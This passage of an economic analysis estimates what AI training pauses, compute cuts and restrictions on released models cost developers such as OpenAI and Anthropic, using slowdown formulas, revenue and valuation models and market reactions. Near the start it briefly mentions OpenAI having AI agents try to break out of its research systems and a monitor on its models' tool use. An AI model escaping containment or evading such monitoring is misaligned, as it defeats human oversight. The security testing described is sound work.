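None of these was a complete stop. OpenAI continued smaller-scale training and evaluations during its August pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The September pause was broader. OpenAI resumed the work on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It announced the restart only on 23 October, after it had barred internet access and fixed the weaknesses it found, according to The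 Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI found some of those weaknesses by having teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, so it was using part of its compute for security work in the meantime.

Neither company has published a dollar figure for any of these stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company's new security measures brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount. It doesn't disclose how many chips the pauses affected or what those chips did instead, so outsiders cannot fill in any term of the formula. The quoted phrase also covers engineering work and lost research time, which would be costs even if every chip had stayed busy.

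OpenAI does give a figure for its new monitoring system, which continues to use compute after the pauses. The system checks the activity of OpenAI's most capable models when they use tools, and uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors. If OpenAI's total compute is fixed, the monitored work has to shrink by about 17% to make room. Over a year, that takes as much compute from this work as a pause of nearly nine weeks. The overhead applies only to the compute that the system monitors, and OpenAI says it varies substantially between workloads.

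Anthropic postponed a training run to improve its protection against theft of its technology, according to The Indian Express (2026), which cites the filing. This may be the delay Amodei announced in November, when he moved the start of pretraining to January. If so, smaller-scale research continued, and Anthropic was so short of compute that it would have had little trouble finding other work for the chips. Under the short-run formula, such a delay would cost almost nothing. Any loss to Anthropic would come from getting its next model later or getting a weaker one.

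## How much a compute cut slows AI progress

No one has measured the effect of cutting a frontier developer's compute tenfold. The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks and covered only part of the work, so they are little help in predicting the effect of a deep cut lasting years. Estimates of how much a cut would delay progress are based on past growth in compute, economic models of research, and experiments on small models. They differ widely, partly because they measure different things.

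### The simplest rule

Suppose that a developer's compute grows *g*-fold a year and a regulator cuts it *k*-fold, once. The developer then has only as much compute as it had some time ago:

setback in years = ln *k* ÷ ln *g*

If compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold cut sets the developer back ln 10 ÷ ln 5, or about 1.4 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Halving its compute sets it back about five months. The same cut causes a longer delay when compute grows more slowly. If compute only doubles each year, a tenfold cut sets the developer back 3.3 years. Growth may well slow, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, because new AI projects take longer to complete and investors prefer to raise spending in steps and check the returns at each step.

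The rule measures the setback in compute, but capability may be set back less, because the developer keeps the models it has trained and the algorithms it has found. With less compute, though, it can run fewer experiments and will find new algorithms more slowly, which the rule doesn't account for. The rule also holds only if compute starts growing fivefold a year again straight after the cut. If the law holds compute at the lower level, the developer falls further behind every year.

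### Past training and new training

An informal 2026 analysis estimates the slowdown factor, *N*, which is how many times longer it takes to get from one capability level to another after a compute cut. It uses a modified version of the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project built to forecast when AI will automate its own development. For a tenfold cut in research compute, the median estimate of *N* is about 6, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8.

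The analysis measures capability by effective compute, which is the number of operations it would take to train an equally good model with 2025 software. If software efficiency doubles, the same number of operations provides twice as much effective compute.

Earlier models calculate effective compute by multiplying all the training compute used so far by the current software efficiency. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes two of them, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE. Multiplying this way overestimates effective compute after a sudden cut. Suppose a developer has used 100 units of training compute and now adds 10 units a year instead of 100, while its software becomes four times as efficient over the next year. The calculation gives 110 × 4, or 440, as if the developer had repeated all its old training with the new software. Only the 10 new units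 benefit from the better software. They are worth between 10 and 40 units, depending on how far the software has improved when they are used, so the total is between 110 and 140.

Multiplying therefore understates the effect of the cut. Dividing the old total by ten would overstate it, because the developer keeps the models it has already trained.

The 2026 analysis adds up new training as it happens. Call effective compute *E*, software efficiency *S*, and the operations spent on training each year *T*. Then:

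yearly addition to *E* = *T* × *S*

rate of progress = *T* × *S* ÷ *E*

A tenfold cut reduces *T* to a tenth, so the rate of progress immediately falls to a tenth. It then partly recovers, because *E* grows slowly while *S* keeps improving. The recovery ends when *E* grows at the same rate as *S*. For example, if effective compute had been growing tenfold a year, it would grow by 26% a year just after the cut. If software efficiency still doubled each year, progress would speed up until effective compute also doubled each year. A brief cut can therefore slow progress nearly tenfold while it lasts. The factor of 6 applies to a cut that lasts long enough for the recovery.

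### Deriving the slowdown factor

How far progress recovers depends on how fast the developer can still improve its software. The analysis uses a standard economic law of research:

growth rate of *S* = *R* ÷ *S*^β

*R* is research effort, the combined output of experiments, human researchers and AI researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, doubling the efficiency of software makes it twice as hard to improve by a given percentage.

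A tenfold compute cut reduces research effort by a smaller factor, *n*, presumably because researchers drop their least useful experiments first. If nothing else changed, software would improve *n* times more slowly. But the developer now trains with a tenth of the compute, so it needs better software to reach the same capability, and better software is harder to improve.

The point where the recovery ends shows how much better the software has to be. There the rate of progress, *T* × *S* ÷ *E*, equals the growth rate of *S*. At any given *E*, the developer has a *T* ten times smaller and a growth rate *N* times smaller than it would have had without the cut. Its software therefore has to be 10 ÷ *N* times as efficient, which makes further improvement harder by a factor of (10 ÷ *N*)^β:

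*N* = *n* × (10 ÷ *N*)^β

Solving for *N* gives:

*N* = *n*^(1/(1+β)) × 10^(β/(1+β))

With *n* = 3.2 and β = 1, *N* is the square root of 32, or about 5.7. As a check, the developer needs software 10 ÷ 5.7, or about 1.77, times as efficient, and 3.2 × 1.77 is again about 5.7. *N* would equal *n* if ideas never got harder to find (β = 0), and would approach 10 if they got harder extremely fast.

| Immediate fall in research effort (*n*) | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
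|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 4.0 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 3.2-fold | 4.7 | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| 5-fold | 6.3 | 7.1 | 7.9 |

For a cut of another size, *k* replaces the 10 and *n* changes too. If each halving of compute reduces research effort by the same percentage, and the values 3.2 and β = 1 are right, halving compute makes progress about 1.7 times slower. The 70% floor in the earlier example, which cut Anthropic's research compute by 55%, would make progress about 1.8 times slower.

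### What the factor of 6 depends on

The analysis compares compute that a regulator cuts and then freezes with compute frozen at its existing level, not with business as usual. A freeze alone can cause a long delay. In one informal run of the AI Futures Model, stopping compute growth at the start of 2027 delayed the Automated Coder, the point at which AI fully automates software engineering, from 2030 to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031. So multiplying today's pace of progress by one-sixth would understate the effect of a cut followed by a freeze.

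The capability level at the time of the cut matters less. With median parameters, *N* stays between 5.2 and about 6 at the levels tested. If the cut comes two years before the Automated Coder, the median drops to about 5.

The values of *n* and β matter more, and both are hard to measure. The AI Futures Model's estimate of how strongly software progress responds to experimental compute comes from a poll of AI researchers, who have never had to work through such a cut. Most of the uncertainty in *N* comes from the current rate of software progress. If software improves quickly for a given growth in research effort, ideas are getting harder to find only slowly, so β is low. In *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, models how soon AI will automate AI research. A higher β is one of the two changes that delay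 automation most in that model, and METR calls its estimates of algorithmic progress "still highly uncertain".

The analysis simplifies by treating all training as one continuous run. Developers sometimes have to start a new model from scratch, which takes much longer with a tenth of the compute, and this would make the real slowdown larger. The analysis also assumes that a developer cuts training, experiments and AI researchers equally. A developer could instead protect whichever it needs most, which would make the slowdown smaller.

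The AI Futures Project also has a stake in the answer, because a large slowdown factor makes its own policy proposal look more workable. In July 2026 it proposed slowing research to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Anyone can check the formula, but the values of *n* and β depend partly on the judgement of people who took part in the project.

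### Progress in proportion to compute growth

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) study what happens to AI progress if compute keeps growing, but more slowly. They measure progress by METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI agent can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. Between 2019 and 2025, the horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

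Their model has two equations. *H* is the horizon, *C* is training compute, *X* is experimental compute and *A* is the efficiency of the algorithms:

*H* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

growth rate of *A* ∝ *X*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The second equation is the same law of research as before, except that experimental compute alone determines research effort. While *X* grows steadily, the growth rate of *A* settles at λ/β times the growth rate of *X*. If training and experiments also keep constant shares of research compute, then:

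growth rate of *H* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth rate of research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1%. Horizons and research compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been roughly constant. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of horizons, which then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

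The researchers applied this to OpenAI's spending forecast, as reported by *The Information*, in which compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. An AI that completes one-month tasks half the time then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because a larger share of the progress towards them comes after compute growth slows.

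These delays assume that compute grows more slowly but is never cut. The same equations also cover a one-off cut. If compute falls tenfold and then grows fivefold a year again, algorithms and horizons in the long run reach each level 1.4 years late, the same delay as under the simplest rule. If compute stays frozen after the cut, growth in horizons fades towards zero. The AI Futures Model predicts a smaller slowdown from a freeze, because it assumes that AI systems that do research keep improving and add to research effort.

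| Method | What happens to compute | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest rule | A tenfold cut, then growth of fivefold a year | 1.4 years behind |
| Slowdown factor | A tenfold cut, then a freeze, compared with a freeze alone | Each step takes about 6 times as long |
| Proportional growth | No cut, but the growth rate halves | Horizons double every 14 months instead of every 7 |

### Testing the proportional model

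Whitfill and colleagues tested one part of their model on two families of language models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in each family differ in size and training compute but use nearly the same algorithms. If γ is constant, a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line with the same slope for both families.

A model's horizon grows roughly as a power of its training compute. The exponent is about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. This single exponent explains 91% of the variation within the groups of results, over about four orders of magnitude in compute. The largest models do somewhat worse than it predicts. Part of the reason may be that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same amount of text, so the balance between model size and data varies between sizes. Correcting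 for this raised the explained variation to 95%.

They do not consider the test decisive. It covers only two families, and they inferred most of the horizons from scores on other benchmarks. It also concerns only training compute, so it offers no evidence on whether fewer experiments slow the discovery of algorithms, which is the more disputed half of the model. If the returns to compute do fall at the top, the delays get longer. With such a curve, AI that can do one-week tasks at 50% reliability arrives seven years late instead of two.

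In newer measurements, METR has found that time horizons have grown faster since 2024 than the seven-month doubling trend, so the projected dates of 2029 and 2033 may both be too late. Unless growth in research compute sped up to match, something other than compute must also be driving the increase.

### Whether AI researchers can make up for lost compute

That other cause could be AI's own contribution to research. Some researchers expect a software-only acceleration, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues exclude this by assumption, because their second equation has no term for labour. When they add human researchers, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of compute slows the growth of horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. But this check leaves out AI researchers, which a company can copy far faster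 than it can hire people.

The disagreement is about whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, a developer with less compute can get the same results by thinking harder about which experiments to run. If they are strong complements, extra researchers mostly wait for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* illustrates the second case with a formula that economists often use:

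pace of progress = (½*K*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

*K* is compute, *L* is labour, and both equal 1 today. The equal weights match Forethought's graph. A negative ρ means the two are complements. With ρ = −0.2, unlimited labour raises the pace to at most 32 times today's. A tenfold compute cut lowers that ceiling to 3.2 times today's pace. So even if compute sets a hard limit, a developer with enough AI researchers could in principle lose 90% of its compute and still progress faster than it does now. In practice, the cut would also leave it less compute to run those researchers.

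The data do not settle whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used 2014–2024 data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their basic model implied that the two are substitutes, but when they allowed for the growing size of the models researchers need to experiment on, the same data implied that they are complements.

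*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists inference for AI researchers and final training as possible bottlenecks on progress besides experiments. A cut in total research compute leaves less for all three, so AI researchers would have to make up for more than a shortage of experiments.

### Innovations that needed few chips

Many important algorithms came from small experiments. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and estimated how much compute the original researchers used in their published experiments. About half of the innovations would have been possible under a cap at the compute used to train GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and about half under a separate cap of eight H100 chips, which together rented for about $22 an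 hour in October 2026. A quarter needed almost no operations because they only made existing calculations run more efficiently, although some of these required many chips for a short test.

Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His compute figures omit failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether ideas held at larger scale, but researchers under a cap would probably use compute more carefully than those in his sample. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount used grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the median such innovation in 2028 will need about 10²⁴ FLOP, and a cap near that level could start to limit this research.

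This can be consistent with a slowdown factor of 6, because Barnett counts discoveries, while the slowdown factor concerns what a developer can achieve with them. A discovery made on eight chips may be of little use to a developer limited to eight chips. The transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, is the clearest example. Its inventors trained their models on a single machine with eight chips, so their work would have been possible under both of Barnett's caps.

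In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared, at different scales, the compute needed by transformers and by LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced. A modern transformer needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a higher level. Extrapolation to 2023 training budgets suggests that the switch to transformers alone reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

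The same pattern appears across their reconstruction of progress from 2012 to 2023. They attribute 88% of the efficiency gain, in logarithmic terms, to two changes whose benefits depend on scale: the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Together, the smaller improvements they tested raised efficiency by less than a factor of ten. A cap that allowed half of all innovations could therefore preserve much more or much less than half of the progress. It could also lead developers to overlook valuable ideas, because a method that helps only in large runs may look unremarkable in a small one.

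The factor of 350 is extrapolated from experiments on transformers with at most 29 million parameters to frontier models with many billions or more, so a small error in the trend would change it considerably. The study also stops in 2023, before reinforcement learning became a major source of progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that a better algorithm gives the same gain at every training budget. It acknowledges that the gain might grow with the budget, but leaves testing this to future work.

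If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the slowdown formula underestimates how much a developer slows when its compute falls. The formula assumes that software efficiency carries over fully to smaller training budgets, so a developer with a tenth of the compute still gets the full benefit of every algorithm it knows. Their result also complicates McCandlish's claim that better algorithms explain much of the recent gain in capability, because some apparent algorithmic progress may come from using the algorithms with increasing amounts of compute.

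### Chinese developers under export controls

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, which makes Chinese developers the closest real-world example of a lasting compute limit. Barnett thinks the controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress there, because Chinese companies already have enough chips for the kinds of experiments he catalogued. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations he lists for DeepSeek-V3, although he warns that developers tend to cite their own work. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is more cautious. It finds that improvements that work without much compute give up to 3.5 times the performance per operation, but that the most valuable improvements depend on large amounts of compute. It concludes that export controls may slow AI progress but cannot fully prevent it.

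According to figures from Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, about 23 times as much as Z.ai and 35 times as much as MiniMax spent in the later periods they examined. If compute grows fivefold a year, the two Chinese companies should be roughly two years behind by the simplest rule. If their models are closer than that, something besides their own compute is helping them catch up. The difference in spending is a poor measure of how much compute the export controls denied them, since both companies are young and much smaller than OpenAI and would have spent less anyway.

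One possible explanation is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. A developer that does this gets part of the benefit of another company's training without paying for the compute. Developers can also use published research and build on models that anyone may download. Chinese developers may also have more compute than expected under the export controls, because they can use chips bought before the controls, rent capacity abroad or buy smuggled hardware. We cannot calculate a slowdown factor from China's record without knowing how much each of these contributed.

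Distillation also makes the Chinese record a better guide to a compute cut at one American developer than to a cut at every frontier developer. A single developer that cut its compute could learn from the stronger models its rivals kept releasing, much as a Chinese company can. If every frontier developer cut its compute at once, there would be no unrestricted leader to copy, and progress would probably slow more than the Chinese experience suggests.

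## What delay costs in revenue and company value

A developer whose next model comes late loses the difference between two revenue forecasts, one with the model on time and one with it late. Not all of that difference is profit, and money lost years from now matters less than money lost today. The cost is therefore a sum over every affected quarter:

cost of delay = sum of (*R* − *D*) × *m* ÷ (1 + *r*)^*t*

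*R* is a quarter's revenue if the model is released on schedule, *D* is its revenue after the delay, and *m* is the share of the lost revenue that would have been profit. The discount rate, *r*, is the yearly return investors expect for the risk, and *t* is the number of years until that quarter. At a discount rate of 12%, a dollar lost a year from now counts as a loss of 89 cents today. Either *R* or *D* is always a guess, because a company either releases its model on time or doesn't.

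### One quarter's delay at Anthropic

Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. It rose to $11.56 billion in the second quarter and $16.96 billion in the third, as Financial Express reports from the amended filing. Suppose that all of this growth came from new models, and that each had arrived a quarter late. Anthropic would have repeated its second-quarter revenue in the third quarter and lost $5.4 billion. (Press reports before the filing gave third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, which makes the loss $5.2 billion.)

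If the company never catches up, it loses some revenue in every later quarter too. Each quarter's delayed revenue equals the previous quarter's revenue on schedule, so most of the terms cancel when the losses are added up:

total revenue lost = latest quarter's revenue on schedule − revenue in the last quarter before the delay

Anthropic's hoped-for valuation of $2 trillion rested on a forecast of $190 billion to $200 billion in revenue for 2028, according to Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller*. That is about $49 billion a quarter. If revenue grew steadily to that level, a one-quarter delay starting in the third quarter of 2026 would cost Anthropic $37 billion in revenue by mid-2028, or about $33 billion discounted at 12%. If Anthropic caught up after a year, it would lose about $15 billion.

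The effect on profit in the first quarter is much less clear. Partner fees and marketing take about 19 cents of each dollar of revenue, so a $5.4 billion fall in revenue would reduce profit by about $4.4 billion if the compute bill stayed the same. But with fewer customers to serve, Anthropic might not have needed the $5 billion of short-term compute it bought that quarter. If it had bought none, profit would have been about $0.6 billion higher despite the lost revenue. In Anthropic's actual results, revenue rose by $5.4 billion, but an operating profit of $974 million became an operating loss of $567 million. Most of the damage from a short delay would therefore come in later quarters.

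### Why the loss is probably smaller

Anthropic's revenue would have grown somewhat without new models. Digiday's *Anthropic's ad bill is soaring, according to IPO filing* reports that Anthropic lists Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, among the reasons its quarterly growth rose from 48% to 132%. If growth had stayed at 48%, revenue in the first quarter of 2026 would have been about $3 billion instead of $4.7 billion. The faster growth therefore added $1.7 billion, or 64% of that quarter's revenue growth. If new models caused the same share of growth in the third quarter, a one-quarter delay would have cost $3.4 billion in revenue instead of $5.4 billion.

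Even the 64% is only a rough guide. Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, a product for office work, in January 2026 and had also cut the price of the November model, as The Irish Times' *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (2026) notes. Either could explain part of the faster growth. But growth might have fallen below 48% without the new model.

More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This figure probably overstates how much Anthropic depends on new releases. When a customer switches from an old Claude model to a new one, all of that customer's spending counts as revenue from the new model, although much of it would have continued without the release.

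Customers can also be slow to leave. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst note on Anthropic, estimates that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to 12 months, while the cost of switching supplier lasts longer. Businesses have built Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into the systems they use to test and release software, so they can't replace it just by choosing another model. Joel Brookhart of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects existing models to keep earning money during a training pause, and told the Los Angeles Times in *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026) that there would be no "material slowdown" in growth.

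### How rivals and falling prices could raise it

The $5.4 billion is an upper bound only if Anthropic keeps all the revenue it already has. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by usage, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Many of them can cut back at any time, so Anthropic may lose existing business as well as growth if a rival releases a better model during the delay.

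Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter even though it kept releasing models throughout, so releasing models on time may not be enough to sustain growth. Zvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown partly to customers' dislike of three recent Claude models and to the strength of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

Prices also fall while a developer waits. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic cut the price of its Opus models by 20% in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. If a delayed Anthropic had to cut all its prices by 20% to keep its customers, and they used no more than before, its second-quarter revenue of $11.56 billion would fall by $2.3 billion. That would bring the loss from a one-quarter delay to $7.7 billion. Lower prices usually encourage more use, so Anthropic would recover some of that revenue.

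### What a delay does to company value

A company's value depends on the profits investors expect over many years. If a delay of *d* years moves all of those profits later and changes nothing else, then:

loss of value = value × (1 − 1 ÷ (1 + *r*)^*d*)

Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the price it set for its November listing, counting shares promised to staff. At an assumed discount rate of 12%, a delay would have these effects:

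| Length of delay | Fall in value | Loss on $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 weeks | 1.3% | $20 billion |
| 3 months | 2.8% | $42 billion |
| 1 year | 10.7% | $161 billion |
| 2 years | 20.3% | $304 billion |

The formula understates the loss by assuming that costs are delayed along with revenue, which take-or-pay contracts mostly prevent, and that the company loses no ground to rivals. It also treats profits from existing models as delayed, though most would arrive on time, and this overstates the loss. The formula is most useful for separating the cost of waiting from the cost of slower growth afterwards. If investors come to expect permanently slower growth, the company can lose much more value than the table shows.

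### McCluskey's model of a two-year pause

Peter McCluskey, an investor, tried to estimate both costs for the whole stock market. He published his model and its code on his blog, Bayesian Investor, in May 2026. The work is informal, and he did it partly because he was concerned about his own AI stocks.

In McCluskey's scenario, an international agency restricts AI development for two years from the start of 2028. Spending on training falls by 90%, and capabilities advance at a fifth of their unregulated speed. The freed chips become cheaper to use, which partly makes up for the lost spending. When the pause ends, regulators let AI progress at half its unrestricted speed. McCluskey compares this with a future in which economic growth rises gradually to 30% a year by 2040. He says this is mostly a guess at what investors will believe in 2028.

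In the model's median result, the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 27.8% immediately, and the loss shrinks to 17.6% after a year.

| Sector | Value before the pause | Immediate fall | Fall after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | 68.9% | 63.9% |
| Chipmakers | $8 trillion | 56.2% | 49.5% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | 43.6% | 34.1% |
| Hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies) | $22 trillion | 34.1% | 23.8% |
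| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | 12.0% | 0.6% |

Interest rates help explain why companies outside AI recover. McCluskey expects rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without any AI regulation, because an unrestricted boom would need enormous amounts of capital. At 11%, $100 of profit ten years from now is worth $35 today, but at 7% it is worth $51.

McCluskey varied his assumptions one at a time, and the length of the pause turned out to matter much less than most of the others:

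| Assumption | Range tested | Immediate fall in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the pause | 1 to 4 years | 27.5% to 29.6% |
| Speed of progress allowed afterwards | 75% to 30% of the unrestricted speed | 24.5% to 30.3% |
| Yearly growth in available compute | 40% to 80% | 24.1% to 30.8% |
| Share of AI's near-term value that needs new training | 0.25 to 0.8 | 22.2% to 31.2% |
| AI's importance to economic growth | 0.4 to 0.95 | 22.5% to 31.8% |

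The revenue forecasts behind these results show why. In the first year of the pause, AI revenue falls by 2% instead of growing by 63%. It grows by 33% in the second year and by 38% in the year after the pause ends, compared with about 60% in each of those years without a pause. An extra year of pause therefore makes one already slow year only slightly slower. Regulation after the pause, however, affects every year until 2040, when AI revenue reaches $26 trillion in the pause scenario and $201 trillion without a pause.

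Nearly all of the lost revenue comes late in the forecast. Before discounting, the loss totals about $543 trillion by 2040, of which only $1.8 trillion falls in the two years of the pause. The model mostly estimates how investors would react to losing a boom they had expected in the 2030s. If investors in 2028 don't expect that boom, share prices will fall less.

The model's summary gives an "implied" loss of $839.5 trillion in the AI sector's market value, which cannot be right because all the companies in the model are worth only $72 trillion before the pause. The figure is 7.5 times the model's $111.9 trillion of foregone AI revenue, so the code may have multiplied that revenue by a typical price-to-sales ratio. Such a ratio applies to one year's revenue, but the $111.9 trillion is a total over many years. The model's losses by sector add up to $20 trillion, or 27.8% of the $72 trillion,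 and do not appear to depend on this mistake.

### How investors reacted in 2026

The nearest thing to a market test of a slowdown came on Monday 14 September, two days after Amodei called for slower AI development and other AI leaders agreed. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that the chipmaker Nvidia closed down 3.3%, its rival AMD 4% and the memory maker Micron about 5%. A fund that tracks the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell only 0.5%.

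Hyperscalers did better than McCluskey's model would suggest. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that shares in Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose that day as investors began to favour companies that could save money by building fewer data centres over those that sell the equipment. But a call for slower development is very different from an enforced two-year pause, and one day's trading isn't enough to predict the effects of such a pause.

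Other news also moved prices that day. Markets expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates for the first time in more than three years, according to Mint's *US market crash*. Altman had said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. Shares in SoftBank, a large OpenAI shareholder, fell 11%, and investors may have been reacting to the postponed listing as much as to the prospect of slower research.

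OpenAI's losses are harder to see because it has no publicly traded shares. At the end of September it held back a new model after poor results in safety tests, as the Los Angeles Times reports in *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Technology shares fell in October, but reports at the time gave reasons other than the delay. Alba, Torrence and Day (2026), in *Anthropic relies on rival Google, Amazon, Microsoft for 48% of revenue*, mention fears that AI spending was outpacing demand, made worse by reports of slower growth at Anthropic.

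Investors reacted strongly to that period of slower growth. They had discussed valuing Anthropic at about $2 trillion, but some lowered their estimates to about $1.5 trillion after the company shared financial details at an investor event, according to The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO*. By the formula above, a delay of about two and a half years would cause the same 25% fall. Falling technology shares probably explain part of the drop, but investors evidently care a great deal about long-term revenue growth.

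Investors seemed much less worried about a short delay. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that it had postponed training a new model by more than a month, yet its shares sold for $83 each, above the planned range of $70 to $78. They closed at $97.17 on 19 November, their first day of trading, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Nasdaq fell 2.3% that day, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

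The share price cannot show what investors thought the delay would cost, because a six-week delay should lower the company's value by only about 1.3%, and analysts' estimates of that value differed by far more. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports a fair value of $92 a share from Morningstar and a two-year target of $155 from Melius Research, which is worth about $124 today if discounted at 12% a year.

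### When a delay becomes a solvency problem

A delay that lowers revenue can threaten a company's survival if its payments are fixed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could strain its cash reserves and make it more likely to default on financing agreements, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

A delay of one quarter would be unlikely to make Anthropic insolvent. It held $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. It then expected to receive about $79.4 billion from its public share sale, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, and another $26 billion from a private sale to companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. About $69.8 billion of its compute commitments fall due within 12 months, and its revenue over those months would come to $67.8 billion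 even if it stopped growing.

Several years without growth would be far more dangerous. About $447.5 billion of the commitments fall due before the end of 2030, according to The Standard. The table below shows what would happen if Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level until then.

| October 2026 to December 2030 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments at the start | $131.8 billion |
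| Proceeds of the November share sales | $105.4 billion |
| Revenue at the third-quarter level | $288.3 billion |
| Committed purchases and leases | −$447.5 billion |
| Partner fees and marketing, at 19% of revenue | −$54.8 billion |
| Left for staff and everything else | $23.2 billion |

The remaining $23.2 billion would have to cover more than four years of salaries and other costs, so Anthropic would probably need new money before the end of 2030. If prices also fell by 20% without any increase in use, Anthropic would be about $23 billion short before paying its staff. The calculation leaves out compute deals with no fixed amount, which could add to its costs. Anthropic could save money by cancelling contracts where the terms allow or renting out unused capacity.

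Raising that money would be harder after a long pause, because investors would see the same slow growth. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below investment grade, and some of its riskier debt yields about 8.5%, according to Zvi. Each extra percentage point of interest on $50 billion of borrowing would cost $500 million a year. Selling shares would also dilute existing owners more. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic could raise $50 billion by selling about 3% of the company. If its value fell by 69%, as frontier developers' value does in McCluskey's model, it would have to sell about 11%.

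The companies that supply Anthropic's compute borrow too. Anthropic warns in its filing that it might not receive all its contracted capacity if partners cannot raise the money to buy chips. A long industry-wide pause could therefore leave a developer short of compute when it is allowed to resume training. The pause would also hurt some of the companies most likely to lend or invest, since Google and Amazon are both shareholders in Anthropic and suppliers to it. Yeni Şafak reports that the International Monetary Fund has warned of a "triple whammy" if AI proves less profitable than expected: share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay and promised revenue would not arrive.

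## What it costs to restrict a model that already exists

Throttling limits a finished model rather than compute, and its cost depends on how much of the model's use it prevents. A developer keeps nearly all of the model's revenue if a filter blocks one request in 2,000, but earns none if it doesn't release the model.

### The forms of throttling and what each one loses

| Form | How it works | Main losses |
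|---|---|---|
| Refusing classes of request | The developer trains the model to decline certain subjects | Legitimate requests on the same subjects |
| Screening | Separate software checks what users ask and what the model answers | Serving compute, and legitimate requests blocked by mistake |
| Vetting users | Only approved organisations get access | Sales to everyone else, and staff to check applicants |
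| Limiting speed or volume | Users wait longer or can ask for less | Sales above the limit, and customers who need fast answers |
| Withholding release | Nobody outside the company can use the model | The whole return on the training run |

The losses can be added up as follows:

cost = *s* × *C* + *m* × (*F* + *L*) + *W*

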